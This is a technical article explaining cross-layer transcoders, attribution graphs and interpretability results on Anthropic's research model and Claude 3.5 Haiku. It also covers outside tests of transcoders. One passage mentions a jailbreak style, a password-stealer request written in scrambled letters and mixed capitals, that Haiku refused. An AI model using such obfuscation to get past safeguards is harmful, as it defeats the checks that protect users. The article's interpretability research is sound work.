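f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)f(1) + D(2→ℓ)f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)f(ℓ)

The matrix D(1→ℓ) holds the vectors that layer-1 features write to the output of layer ℓ. The reconstruction of layer 3's output is therefore the sum of what features in layers 1, 2 and 3 write to it. If the sum for each layer had only its last term, D(ℓ→ℓ)f(ℓ), each layer would have an ordinary transcoder.

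The JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. A ReLU with a constant of −0.5 added to its input would also switch on at 0.5, but it would turn 0.6 into 0.1, so a high threshold would weaken the feature even when it was on.

Training minimizes the sum of two quantities. The first is the reconstruction error, added up over all the layers:

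‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖² + ‖ŷ(2) − y(2)‖² + … + ‖ŷ(L) − y(L)‖²

The second is a sparsity penalty, added up over all the features in all the layers:

λ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the vector made by joining all its decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for SAEs and crosscoders sets c to 4. Then a feature for which ‖dᵢ‖ × fᵢ is 0.1 adds about 0.38 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.96, and one at 5 or 10 adds almost exactly 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. The L1 penalty that the fellows used, by contrast, keeps growing with a feature's strength, which pushes strong features to be weaker than they should be.

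The penalty also does little to discourage a feature from writing to many layers. In the October experiments, the team added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so a feature that wrote a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers counted nine times as much as one that wrote a vector of the same length to a single layer. The joined vector has a length of only √9 = 3, and tanh then caps the feature's penalty at λ.

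The January recipe also adds a small penalty for features that are not firing, which pushes them towards firing and leaves fewer permanently dead. The jump at the threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate slope near it.

The main cost of the design is the number of decoder vectors. Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in the first of these needs 17 decoder vectors, a feature in the second needs 16, and a feature in the last needs one. With equal numbers of features per layer, that makes

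17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153

sets of decoder vectors, where per-layer transcoders have 17, so a CLT has nine times as many. The number of encoder vectors stays the same.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the same number of features at each layer, a feature has an average of (L + 1)/2 decoder vectors, where L is the number of MLP layers in the model. This average grows with depth and is already 6.5 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The CLT that Goodfire trained for that model has 49,152 features per layer, so it has about 3.8 million decoder vectors. These contain 2.9 billion numbers, while the language model itself has about 120 million parameters. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that many of the decoder parameters were unnecessary. They suggested, but had not tested, that all features might be able to share one linear map from each layer to the next, instead of each having its own decoder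 vector for every later layer.

### From the CLT to a copy of the model

Ameisen and colleagues use the CLT in two versions of the language model. One, the full replacement model, runs attention as usual but replaces every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction. Errors build up from layer to layer, as they probably did in the fellows' test on GPT-2 small. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's only about half the time.

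For circuit tracing they use the local replacement model, which holds for a single prompt. They build it in four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
3. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction.
4. For each layer and token, add back the difference between the real output and the reconstruction, as a constant.

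On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds, so researchers can treat it as one large, ordinary neural network that spans all the tokens. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains that the same correction for SAEs, adding the error back in, stops inaccuracies from building up but lets information pass through the model without any feature representing it.

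An exact match also does not show that the two models work the same way. Take the earlier neuron that computes ReLU(s + t − 1), and suppose a CLT has learned to predict its output as 0.8s, ignoring t. When s and t are both 1, the neuron outputs 1 and the CLT predicts 0.8, so the correction is 0.2 and the local replacement model matches the neuron exactly. If a researcher sets t to 0, the real neuron drops to 0 but the replacement stays at 1. Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model to approximating a curve near a single point, which can be inaccurate further away.

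Merging copies of a feature across layers also risks misrepresenting the model's mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, because the CLT's Copenhagen features are in layer 1 and write directly to the later layers. If the original model does work through such an exchange, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in October that the causal description a crosscoder provides probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

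### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the active features on each token, the vectors of the prompt's tokens, the errors, and the likely next tokens. Edges lead only into features and next tokens, so the graph shows how errors influence other nodes but doesn't explain the errors themselves.

The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by its connection to the later one. Suppose the earlier feature is in layer 3 and has strength f, and the later one is in layer 6 and has encoder vector e. The earlier feature can reach it through what it writes to layers 3, 4 and 5, so the edge is

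f × [e·(J(3)d(3)) + e·(J(4)d(4)) + e·(J(5)d(5))]

Here d(3) is the vector that the earlier feature writes to layer 3, and the matrix J(3) again carries it forward to the later feature, with attention and normalisation held fixed. J(3) is a sum over all routes between the two, which may stay in the same token's residual stream or pass through one or more attention heads to another token's.

If each J leaves its vector unchanged and the dot products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they add up to a connection of 0.9. Multiplying by a strength of 3 gives an edge of 2.7. Per-layer transcoders would need separate features in layers 4 and 5 to supply the 0.3 and the 0.1.

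To find the edges into a node, the team carries the node's encoder vector backward through the frozen model and takes its dot product with the active features' outputs along the way. One backward pass gives all the edges into that node, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

### Pruning

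Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which matter, Ameisen and colleagues make all the weights positive and then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² those that pass through one other node, and so on.

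For example, suppose a next token receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. Their shares are 75% and 25%. If an earlier feature Z supplies half of X's input and all of Y's, its influence is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

Z supports the token through X and suppresses it through Y, so its effects partly cancel. Both routes count, because the aim is to find the nodes that matter in either direction.

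The team ranks the nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by each token's probability, and keeps the top nodes that make up about 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to the node it leads to by that node's influence, and keeps the top edges that make up about 98% of that total. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth and the number of edges to a five-hundredth.

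The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers combine the three into one box in the simplified diagram. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. The finished diagram therefore depends on the researchers' judgement as well as on the algorithm.

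### How the two methods differ

The table compares the fellows' method with the one Anthropic published in 2025.

| Part of the method | Fellows | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Features | One transcoder per layer | One CLT for all layers |
| Starting point | A chosen feature on one token | The likely next tokens |
| Attention and normalisation | Held at their values for the prompt | The same |
| Attention heads | Steps along a path | Included in the edges |
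| What to keep | The k largest paths at each step | The nodes with the most influence over all paths |
| Features that suppress others | Ranked last | Ranked by size, whatever the sign |
| Transcoder error | Error nodes added at the end | Error nodes present from the start |

Ameisen and colleagues said their work differed from that of the fellows and Ge's group in four ways: it used crosscoders to absorb redundant features, pruned more globally, included error nodes, and had more powerful visualisation tools. Crosscoders are the largest change because they alter the features themselves.

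The two methods also prune differently, which can change a feature's measured influence. Suppose an early feature acts on an output through 20 later features, each of which supplies 5% of the output's input and gets all its input from the early feature. Anthropic's method gives the early feature an influence of 20 × 0.05 = 1. With k set to 10, the fellows' search would follow only 10 of the later features and count half of the early feature's contribution. But Anthropic's method requires building the whole graph before pruning, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts. For those, the team can start at the output and repeatedly trace back from the k most influential nodes found so far, which is much closer to the fellows' search.

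Error nodes are not one of Anthropic's additions. The fellows already had them in April 2024, although *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* says only that they "can be added". The fellows' error nodes also include constants and the paths that the search dropped. In Anthropic's graphs, each error node represents the CLT's inaccuracy at one layer and token, so researchers can measure how much of an explanation depends on things the CLT failed to capture.

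The fellows released visualisation code that displays a single feature's activity in a programming notebook. With Anthropic's interface, researchers can click through an entire graph, inspect features as they go and group them. Anthropic also released a simplified version for anyone to use.

The list leaves out the treatment of attention heads. In the fellows' method, a path passes through a particular head, so a researcher can see which one carried the information. Anthropic's edges add the contributions of all the heads together, which makes the graph smaller but doesn't show which head was involved. The list also omits how each team checked its work. Anthropic's team checked its graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects, while the fellows checked their guesses about features against the text.

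Both groups also looked for connections that hold across prompts. For a CLT, the fixed connection is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Since the largest of these are often not the ones that matter on real text, the fellows had also averaged actual contributions over a dataset. Ameisen and colleagues went a step further and gave more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strong, because weak activations are often harder to interpret:

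(average of fᵢ × fⱼ) ÷ (average of fⱼ) × fixed connection

Here, i is the earlier feature and j is the later one. Suppose feature j has strength 8 on one token, 2 on another and 0 elsewhere. An earlier feature with strength 1 on only the first token scores 0.8 times its fixed connection, and one with strength 1 on only the second scores 0.2 times its fixed connection. An unweighted average would rank them equally if their fixed connections were the same. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this weighting removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list, but it also raised some connections that were tiny to begin with. It handles suppression badly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

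Most of Anthropic's procedure does not depend on the CLT. To draw and prune a graph, researchers need units that each have an input direction, an output direction and an activation on the prompt. Per-layer transcoder features and ordinary neurons have all three. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that "alternatives like per-layer transcoders or even MLP neurons can be used instead" and would still give useful insights. They preferred CLTs because the resulting circuits were simpler, which they thought justified the cost of training, but they expected researchers to find something better eventually.

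## What Anthropic's larger experiments found, and what they took

Anthropic's team published two long papers about its CLTs on 27 March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described the circuit-tracing method and tested it, mostly on the 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The team trained CLTs of several sizes, from 300,000 to 10 million features for the research model and from 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku.

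### How closely the CLTs matched the models

In the hardest test, the full replacement model using the largest CLT for the research model matched the original's top next token on 50% of prompts. The prompts were short passages sampled at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The team kept only passages where the research model had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

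This rule removes easy cases, such as the end of a stock phrase, where almost any copy would agree with the original. It also removes tokens the model got wrong, where it often gave several options similar probabilities and a copy would be more likely to differ. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%. The figure is also not comparable with the fellows' result for GPT-2 small, because the fellows measured loss.

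The same CLT used an average of 88 features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, where 0% would be a perfect copy of the MLP layers' outputs. The largest CLT for Haiku had three times as many features in total and used 235 per token, but its error was nearly twice as large, at 21.7%.

To test whether the features were interpretable, the team gave Claude two guessing tasks. In one, Claude read passages that activate each of two features, then guessed which feature a new passage had activated. In the other, it guessed which of two nearly identical prompts had activated a given feature. Scores rose with the size of the CLT. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training.

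### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

With the same number of features, CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on next-token agreement, reconstruction and interpretability. They also gave more complete graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues measured with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

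The team gave example scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ, possibly because of path length. Suppose errors supply 20% of the input to every node. A two-step path then avoids errors 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, but a four-step path does so only 41% of the time. CLT graphs do have shorter paths. On another prompt, about capital cities, the average length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. These figures each come from one prompt, but CLTs also did better on average over a test set of 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the graphs more than any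 other change the team tried.

The research model's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has about five times as many parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because it has extra decoder vectors. Per-layer transcoders can therefore have many more features for the same training compute. When the two were compared at equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about the same on others. The team concluded that CLTs used compute at least as efficiently, and probably more so. Their advantage is much less clear, though, than when both have the same number of features.

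### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. There are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so the team ran them all and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one square for each pair. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to only one of the numbers appears as a stripe.

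The graph shows Haiku working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately:

- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
- **Size.** Features for the rough size of each number activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which contributes to a feature for sums near 92.

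The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The team called the features for combinations "lookup table" features. A short argument shows why the model needs a step like this. Before its threshold, a feature simply adds what it receives from each of the two numbers. If p(a) is the contribution of the first number and q(b) that of the second, then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

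Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Then it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because each number adds its own contribution to the feature's input, and both sets of pairs use the same four numbers. A feature therefore cannot pick out a sum directly from the two numbers.

To test the graph, the team pushed groups of features to negative values inside Haiku and observed the effect on the others. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature weakened all the features that compute the last digit but left the size features mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the earlier size features weakened the later ones but did not change the last digit.

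By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the two calculations are largely separate, but the team could not predict every answer exactly from the graph.

The team also used the grids to find mistakes in its labels. Working only from example texts, the researchers had mistaken the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature for one that responds to sums ending in 5. Most features have no grid to check against, so similar mistakes probably went unnoticed elsewhere. The team was especially concerned about features involved in refusing requests, which come in dozens of slightly different kinds.

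### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues began with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph, which came from the CLT with 30 million features, contained evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both fed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

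The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any tests. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression tests, because suppressing features can disrupt a computation in many ways, while "Sacramento" is the answer to expect if Haiku looks up the capital of whatever state the features represent. The team also swapped in places that are not US states. Some of these swaps worked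 only when the team activated the new features more strongly, so such places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

### How much the intervention tests can confirm

These tests do not check every arrow in a graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. If researchers suppress A and hold attention fixed, B is almost certain to weaken as predicted, because the experiment and the graph use the same encoder and decoder vectors. The informative result is whether the effect also reaches C and the word. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regarded changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

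The researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they ran the tests. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they had to choose the last layer at which to change its output, and they usually picked the one that gave the largest effect. Switching features off was often not enough to change the answer, so they pushed the features to negative values, sometimes several times their original size. They suspected that switching the features off left part of each mechanism running because their features captured only some of it. The case studies therefore show that these features can change Haiku's answers in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute.

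Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its activation strength or its direct connection to the output did.

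The results were worse when the team compared how the same change spreads through the research model and through the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly until someone intervenes. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the real effect, a similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So at that layer, the replacement gets the effect's size about right, and most of the error is in the effect's direction.

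The discrepancies grew over the following layers, and after many layers the size of the effect could be badly wrong. The team suspected this was because the local replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, while the original model rescales its residual stream after a change. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they were less accurate on size and showed signs of being slightly less accurate on direction. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate as CLTs on direction, but their errors in size grew slightly faster after several layers.

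### Prompts the graphs could not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their case studies from these successes, which they called a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what Haiku was doing.

The method often fails because it keeps attention fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why an attention head attended to it. In small models, the explanation is an induction head, which researchers had already described in 2021, so the new method explained less here than the old one.

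Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When the team asked Haiku which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on option B. It did not show how Haiku determined that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and when they activated these on option C, Haiku answered "C". The answer cannot change while attention is held fixed, so the choice must depend on where the heads attend. The researchers did not know which heads were involved or whether those heads read the three features directly.

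Error nodes can also hide the explanation, particularly on unusual text. The team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled letters and mixed capitals, and Haiku refused. The researchers could see refusal features at the start of Haiku's reply, but they could not trace what had activated them because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This matters for safety because people trying to get around a model's restrictions often use strange text.

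Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph for the basketball player Michael Jordan alone would have left out the suppressed features, so the researchers had to compare prompts about him with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin to find this circuit.

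Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. One feature in the smallest CLT was active on six, but in the largest CLT, almost half of the features for "during" were active on only one prompt. A larger CLT therefore captures more of the model but splits it into more pieces, which researchers have to group by hand.

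Pruning involves a similar compromise between detail and readability. For one acronym prompt, the team's default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. Raising the score to 0.87 required keeping 236 nodes.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the fellows said their primary motivation was connections that hold for every input. Anthropic's CLTs have such connections too, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them "rather difficult to understand". For example, the strongest connections of the research model's feature for names of games included some to other game features, but also some to features for calendar dates, car design and peptides.

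One reason is interference between overlapping feature directions. A feature for saying "15", for example, also raises the scores of "gag", "duty" and "temper". This barely affects the model's predictions, because "duty" is still very unlikely to come next when the feature is active. But it makes the list of connections misleading.

The team checked how common this was by examining all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the top one in a million positive connections by size, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, and so had no effect on any of that text. Some of these connections may matter on rarer text, so the team called the result only suggestive.

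Accidental connections become a bigger problem as the number of features grows. Suppose one in a million is large enough to look real. A feature compared with the 24,576 features of one of the fellows' transcoders will rarely have such a connection, but a feature compared with 10 million others will have about ten, which can easily outnumber the few connections that matter.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, wrote that interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for understanding a whole model at once, and that avoiding it had been Anthropic's main reason for studying single prompts. In their simplest experiment, they trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two networks that started from different random values agreed on the useful connections but had unrelated accidental ones. In principle, researchers could tell which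 connections are useful by removing each connection in turn and measuring how much the loss rises. But a CLT with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs, far too many to test this way. Keeping only the largest connections does not work either, because useful and accidental connections overlap in size.

The other reason is that the basic fixed connection leaves out what features contribute to each other through attention heads. Each head, and each chain of heads, adds another connection for every pair of features, and how much these connections matter depends on the prompt. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes the same complication and deals with it by freezing attention and normalisation.

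There were exceptions. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. The feature for sums ending in 5 received input from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8", among others. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature also fed into features for sums ending in 15, 25 and 35, which are irrelevant to 36 + 59 but would matter for other problems. These fixed connections gave the team a general account of addition, which a graph of a single prompt could not. In Haiku, the team also saw that a general feature for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

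The analysis of addition worked because the team could list every relevant input and discard the features that never fired on any of them. Nobody can do this for most behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues described connections that hold for every input as the long-term goal of circuit research, and acknowledged that their own graphs fall short because each one holds for only one prompt.

### People, computing power and scale

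The two projects differed greatly in size.

| | Fellows, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the main paper | 3 | 27 |
| Funding and computing power | Computing power from Yale; funding from AI Safety Support, the Long-Term Future Fund and the US National Science Foundation | Anthropic's own staff and computing cluster |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B | An 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
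| Features | 24,576 per layer of GPT-2 small, or 294,912 in total | 300,000 to 10 million for the research model; 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku |
| Training | About half an hour on one GPU for each GPT-2 transcoder | About 3 billion tokens for the largest research-model CLT and 16 billion for the largest Haiku CLT |
| Released | Transcoders for GPT-2 small and the code for tracing circuits | Interactive graphs, a simplified version of the interface and advice on training CLTs |

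The fellows' twelve transcoders for GPT-2 small have almost exactly as many features in total as Anthropic's smallest CLTs, and Anthropic's largest CLT has about a hundred times as many. The fellows' transcoders took half an hour each to train, or about six hours of GPU time for the set. Anthropic's 27 authors included people who built the training system and the interface, and they thanked other teams at the company for training the models and running the cluster.

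The fellows worked on open models and released their transcoders, so anyone could rerun their experiments. Neither of Anthropic's models is open. Other researchers could click through the published graphs, but they had to train transcoders on another model to test the method themselves.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many H100-hours this would take for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. An H100 is an Nvidia GPU widely used to train AI.

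| Model | Features in the CLT | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, the smaller CLT would take a little over a day to train and the larger one about 20 days. The larger one needs 18 times as much compute. It has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many training tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes from the larger underlying model, which gives each feature longer vectors and more layers to write to.

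A university group could therefore afford the first and, with some planning, the second. But the estimates assume a single successful run in which the GPUs work at half their theoretical speed. Test runs would add to the cost, and training efficiently is an engineering problem. In Anthropic's set-up, the amount of data each GPU exchanges with the others is larger for a CLT than for per-layer transcoders by a factor equal to the number of layers. The team thought code that skips inactive features could greatly reduce the computation, but had not written any.

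## What outside tests say about transcoders

Tests by other researchers support the fellows' claim that transcoder features are at least as easy to interpret as SAE features. They give less support to the idea that a transcoder reaches its output in the same way as the layer it replaces, and on this point CLTs look worse than per-layer transcoders. Some of the testers were not fully independent, because they had ties to Anthropic or MATS or were proposing rival methods.

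### Transcoders against SAEs

EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, ran a broader comparison than the fellows had. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained networks on the MLP layers of four models with 160 million to 2 billion parameters. They dropped the L1 penalty and kept only the k most active features on each token, so the networks were equally sparse.

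The language model Llama 3.1 70B did the rating. It read 40 passages that activated a feature, some strongly and some weakly, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether new passages activate the feature ("detection") and whether the words marked in a new passage are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing"). Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

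The researchers also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the layer's input to its output:

TC(x) = Df + Sx + b

The matrix S is learned along with the other parameters. Paulo and colleagues believe that it handles the roughly linear part of the layer's computation, so the features can represent the rest. The table gives fuzzing scores and the percentage by which the language model's loss rose when each network's output replaced the layer's.

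| Model | k | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
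| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SAEs on interpretability, and detection scores show the same pattern. The fellows had found transcoders only on par with SAEs. Paulo and colleagues filled a gap in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by rating SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output, not its input. Their explanations of transcoder features also held up better on weak activations, which the fellows had not rated.

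The accuracy results support the fellows' claim less well. The plain transcoder raised the loss more than the SAE did in both comparisons that included it. On the three larger models, Paulo and colleagues tested only the skip version. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although more features should help, so the figures probably vary a lot between training runs. The test therefore supports "parity or better" on accuracy for skip transcoders, but not for the plain transcoders the fellows used.

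Paulo and colleagues expected the lower error to make skip transcoders better for tracing circuits, but they did not trace any. The linear path S should preserve fixed connections between features, since if an earlier feature writes the direction d and a later one reads the direction e, the path only adds the constant e·(Sd) to their connection. But S has no features, so a researcher can't easily tell what it does.

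### Why a sparse copy works on real text

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, offered a reason why a layer with thousands of active neurons might have a good sparse copy. A mixture of experts is a layer made up of many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If every expert is a single neuron, the layer is close to a transcoder, except that the router decides which neurons take part.

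Boix-Adsera trained mixtures with 10,000 and 100,000 experts to copy the middle MLP layer of three models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. On activations from real text, the mixtures were more accurate than dense networks with the same number of active neurons, and in some cases they matched dense networks with eight times as many. This advantage almost disappeared when Boix-Adsera repeated the experiment with random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

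A simple case shows why the inputs matter. Suppose a layer only has to return its input, a vector with d entries. If fewer than d/2 neurons are active, they can read fewer than d/2 combinations of those entries, and they lose the rest. Gaussian vectors vary in every direction, so this loss is large, and Boix-Adsera proved that no mixture of reasonable size can avoid it. But if each input combines only a few directions from a fixed list, one expert per direction is enough, because the router can switch on the experts for the directions that are present and each expert passes its own direction along. The superposition hypothesis describes a model's activations as much like this second kind of input.

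The best copies also had a small dense part that was active on every token. For Pythia-70M, a copy with 256 active neurons left 3.0% of the variance unexplained when the router chose all of them, and 2.3% when half were always on. Like the success of skip transcoders, this suggests that some of what an MLP layer computes does not break up into sparse features.

The result also implies that if a sparse copy works because of the structure of its inputs, it may stop working on inputs with a different structure.

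### The right output by a different route

The main objection to transcoders is that a transcoder may produce the right output by a mechanism the original layer does not use. Olah (2025), of Anthropic, stated this most clearly in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. He compared the problem to sorting a list, where different algorithms can produce the same result. A transcoder's account of the computation can therefore be wrong even if every feature is interpretable and the error is low. Olah thought researchers, himself included, had underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders.

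Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each entry of its input. Two features per entry, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), compute this exactly, and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds them. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 in the others. The transcoder learned a feature for that input. This makes the activations sparser, because one feature is active instead of three, but the layer itself does not treat this input differently from any other.

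For instance, suppose the new feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that strength to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the third entry drops to 0.5, the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, while the layer returns 1, 1, 0.5. A researcher who traced the first output through this feature would wrongly conclude that that output depends on all three entries.

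Olah also gave reasons not to despair. Each transcoder has to predict the real output of one layer using a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the layer's. Researchers can also add a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, this penalty removed the memorised feature. Olah did not think the two Jacobians should match exactly in a real model, because neurons that several features share add small effects that are not worth copying.

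Many tests that seem to support transcoders do not address this objection, because they compare only outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, got qualitatively the same images, and concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis. But a replacement that worked quite differently from the original could pass either test.

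### Do per-layer transcoders copy the mechanism?

Two tests from October 2026 compared transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate, with differing results. The less favourable one, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Mateusz Piotrowski works at Anthropic, and Stepan Shabalin, who also co-wrote the EleutherAI paper, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

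They found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. In late layers, these "neuron features" typically account for around half of all feature activity. Chalnev had seen something similar in January 2024 and called such features "neuron simulators".

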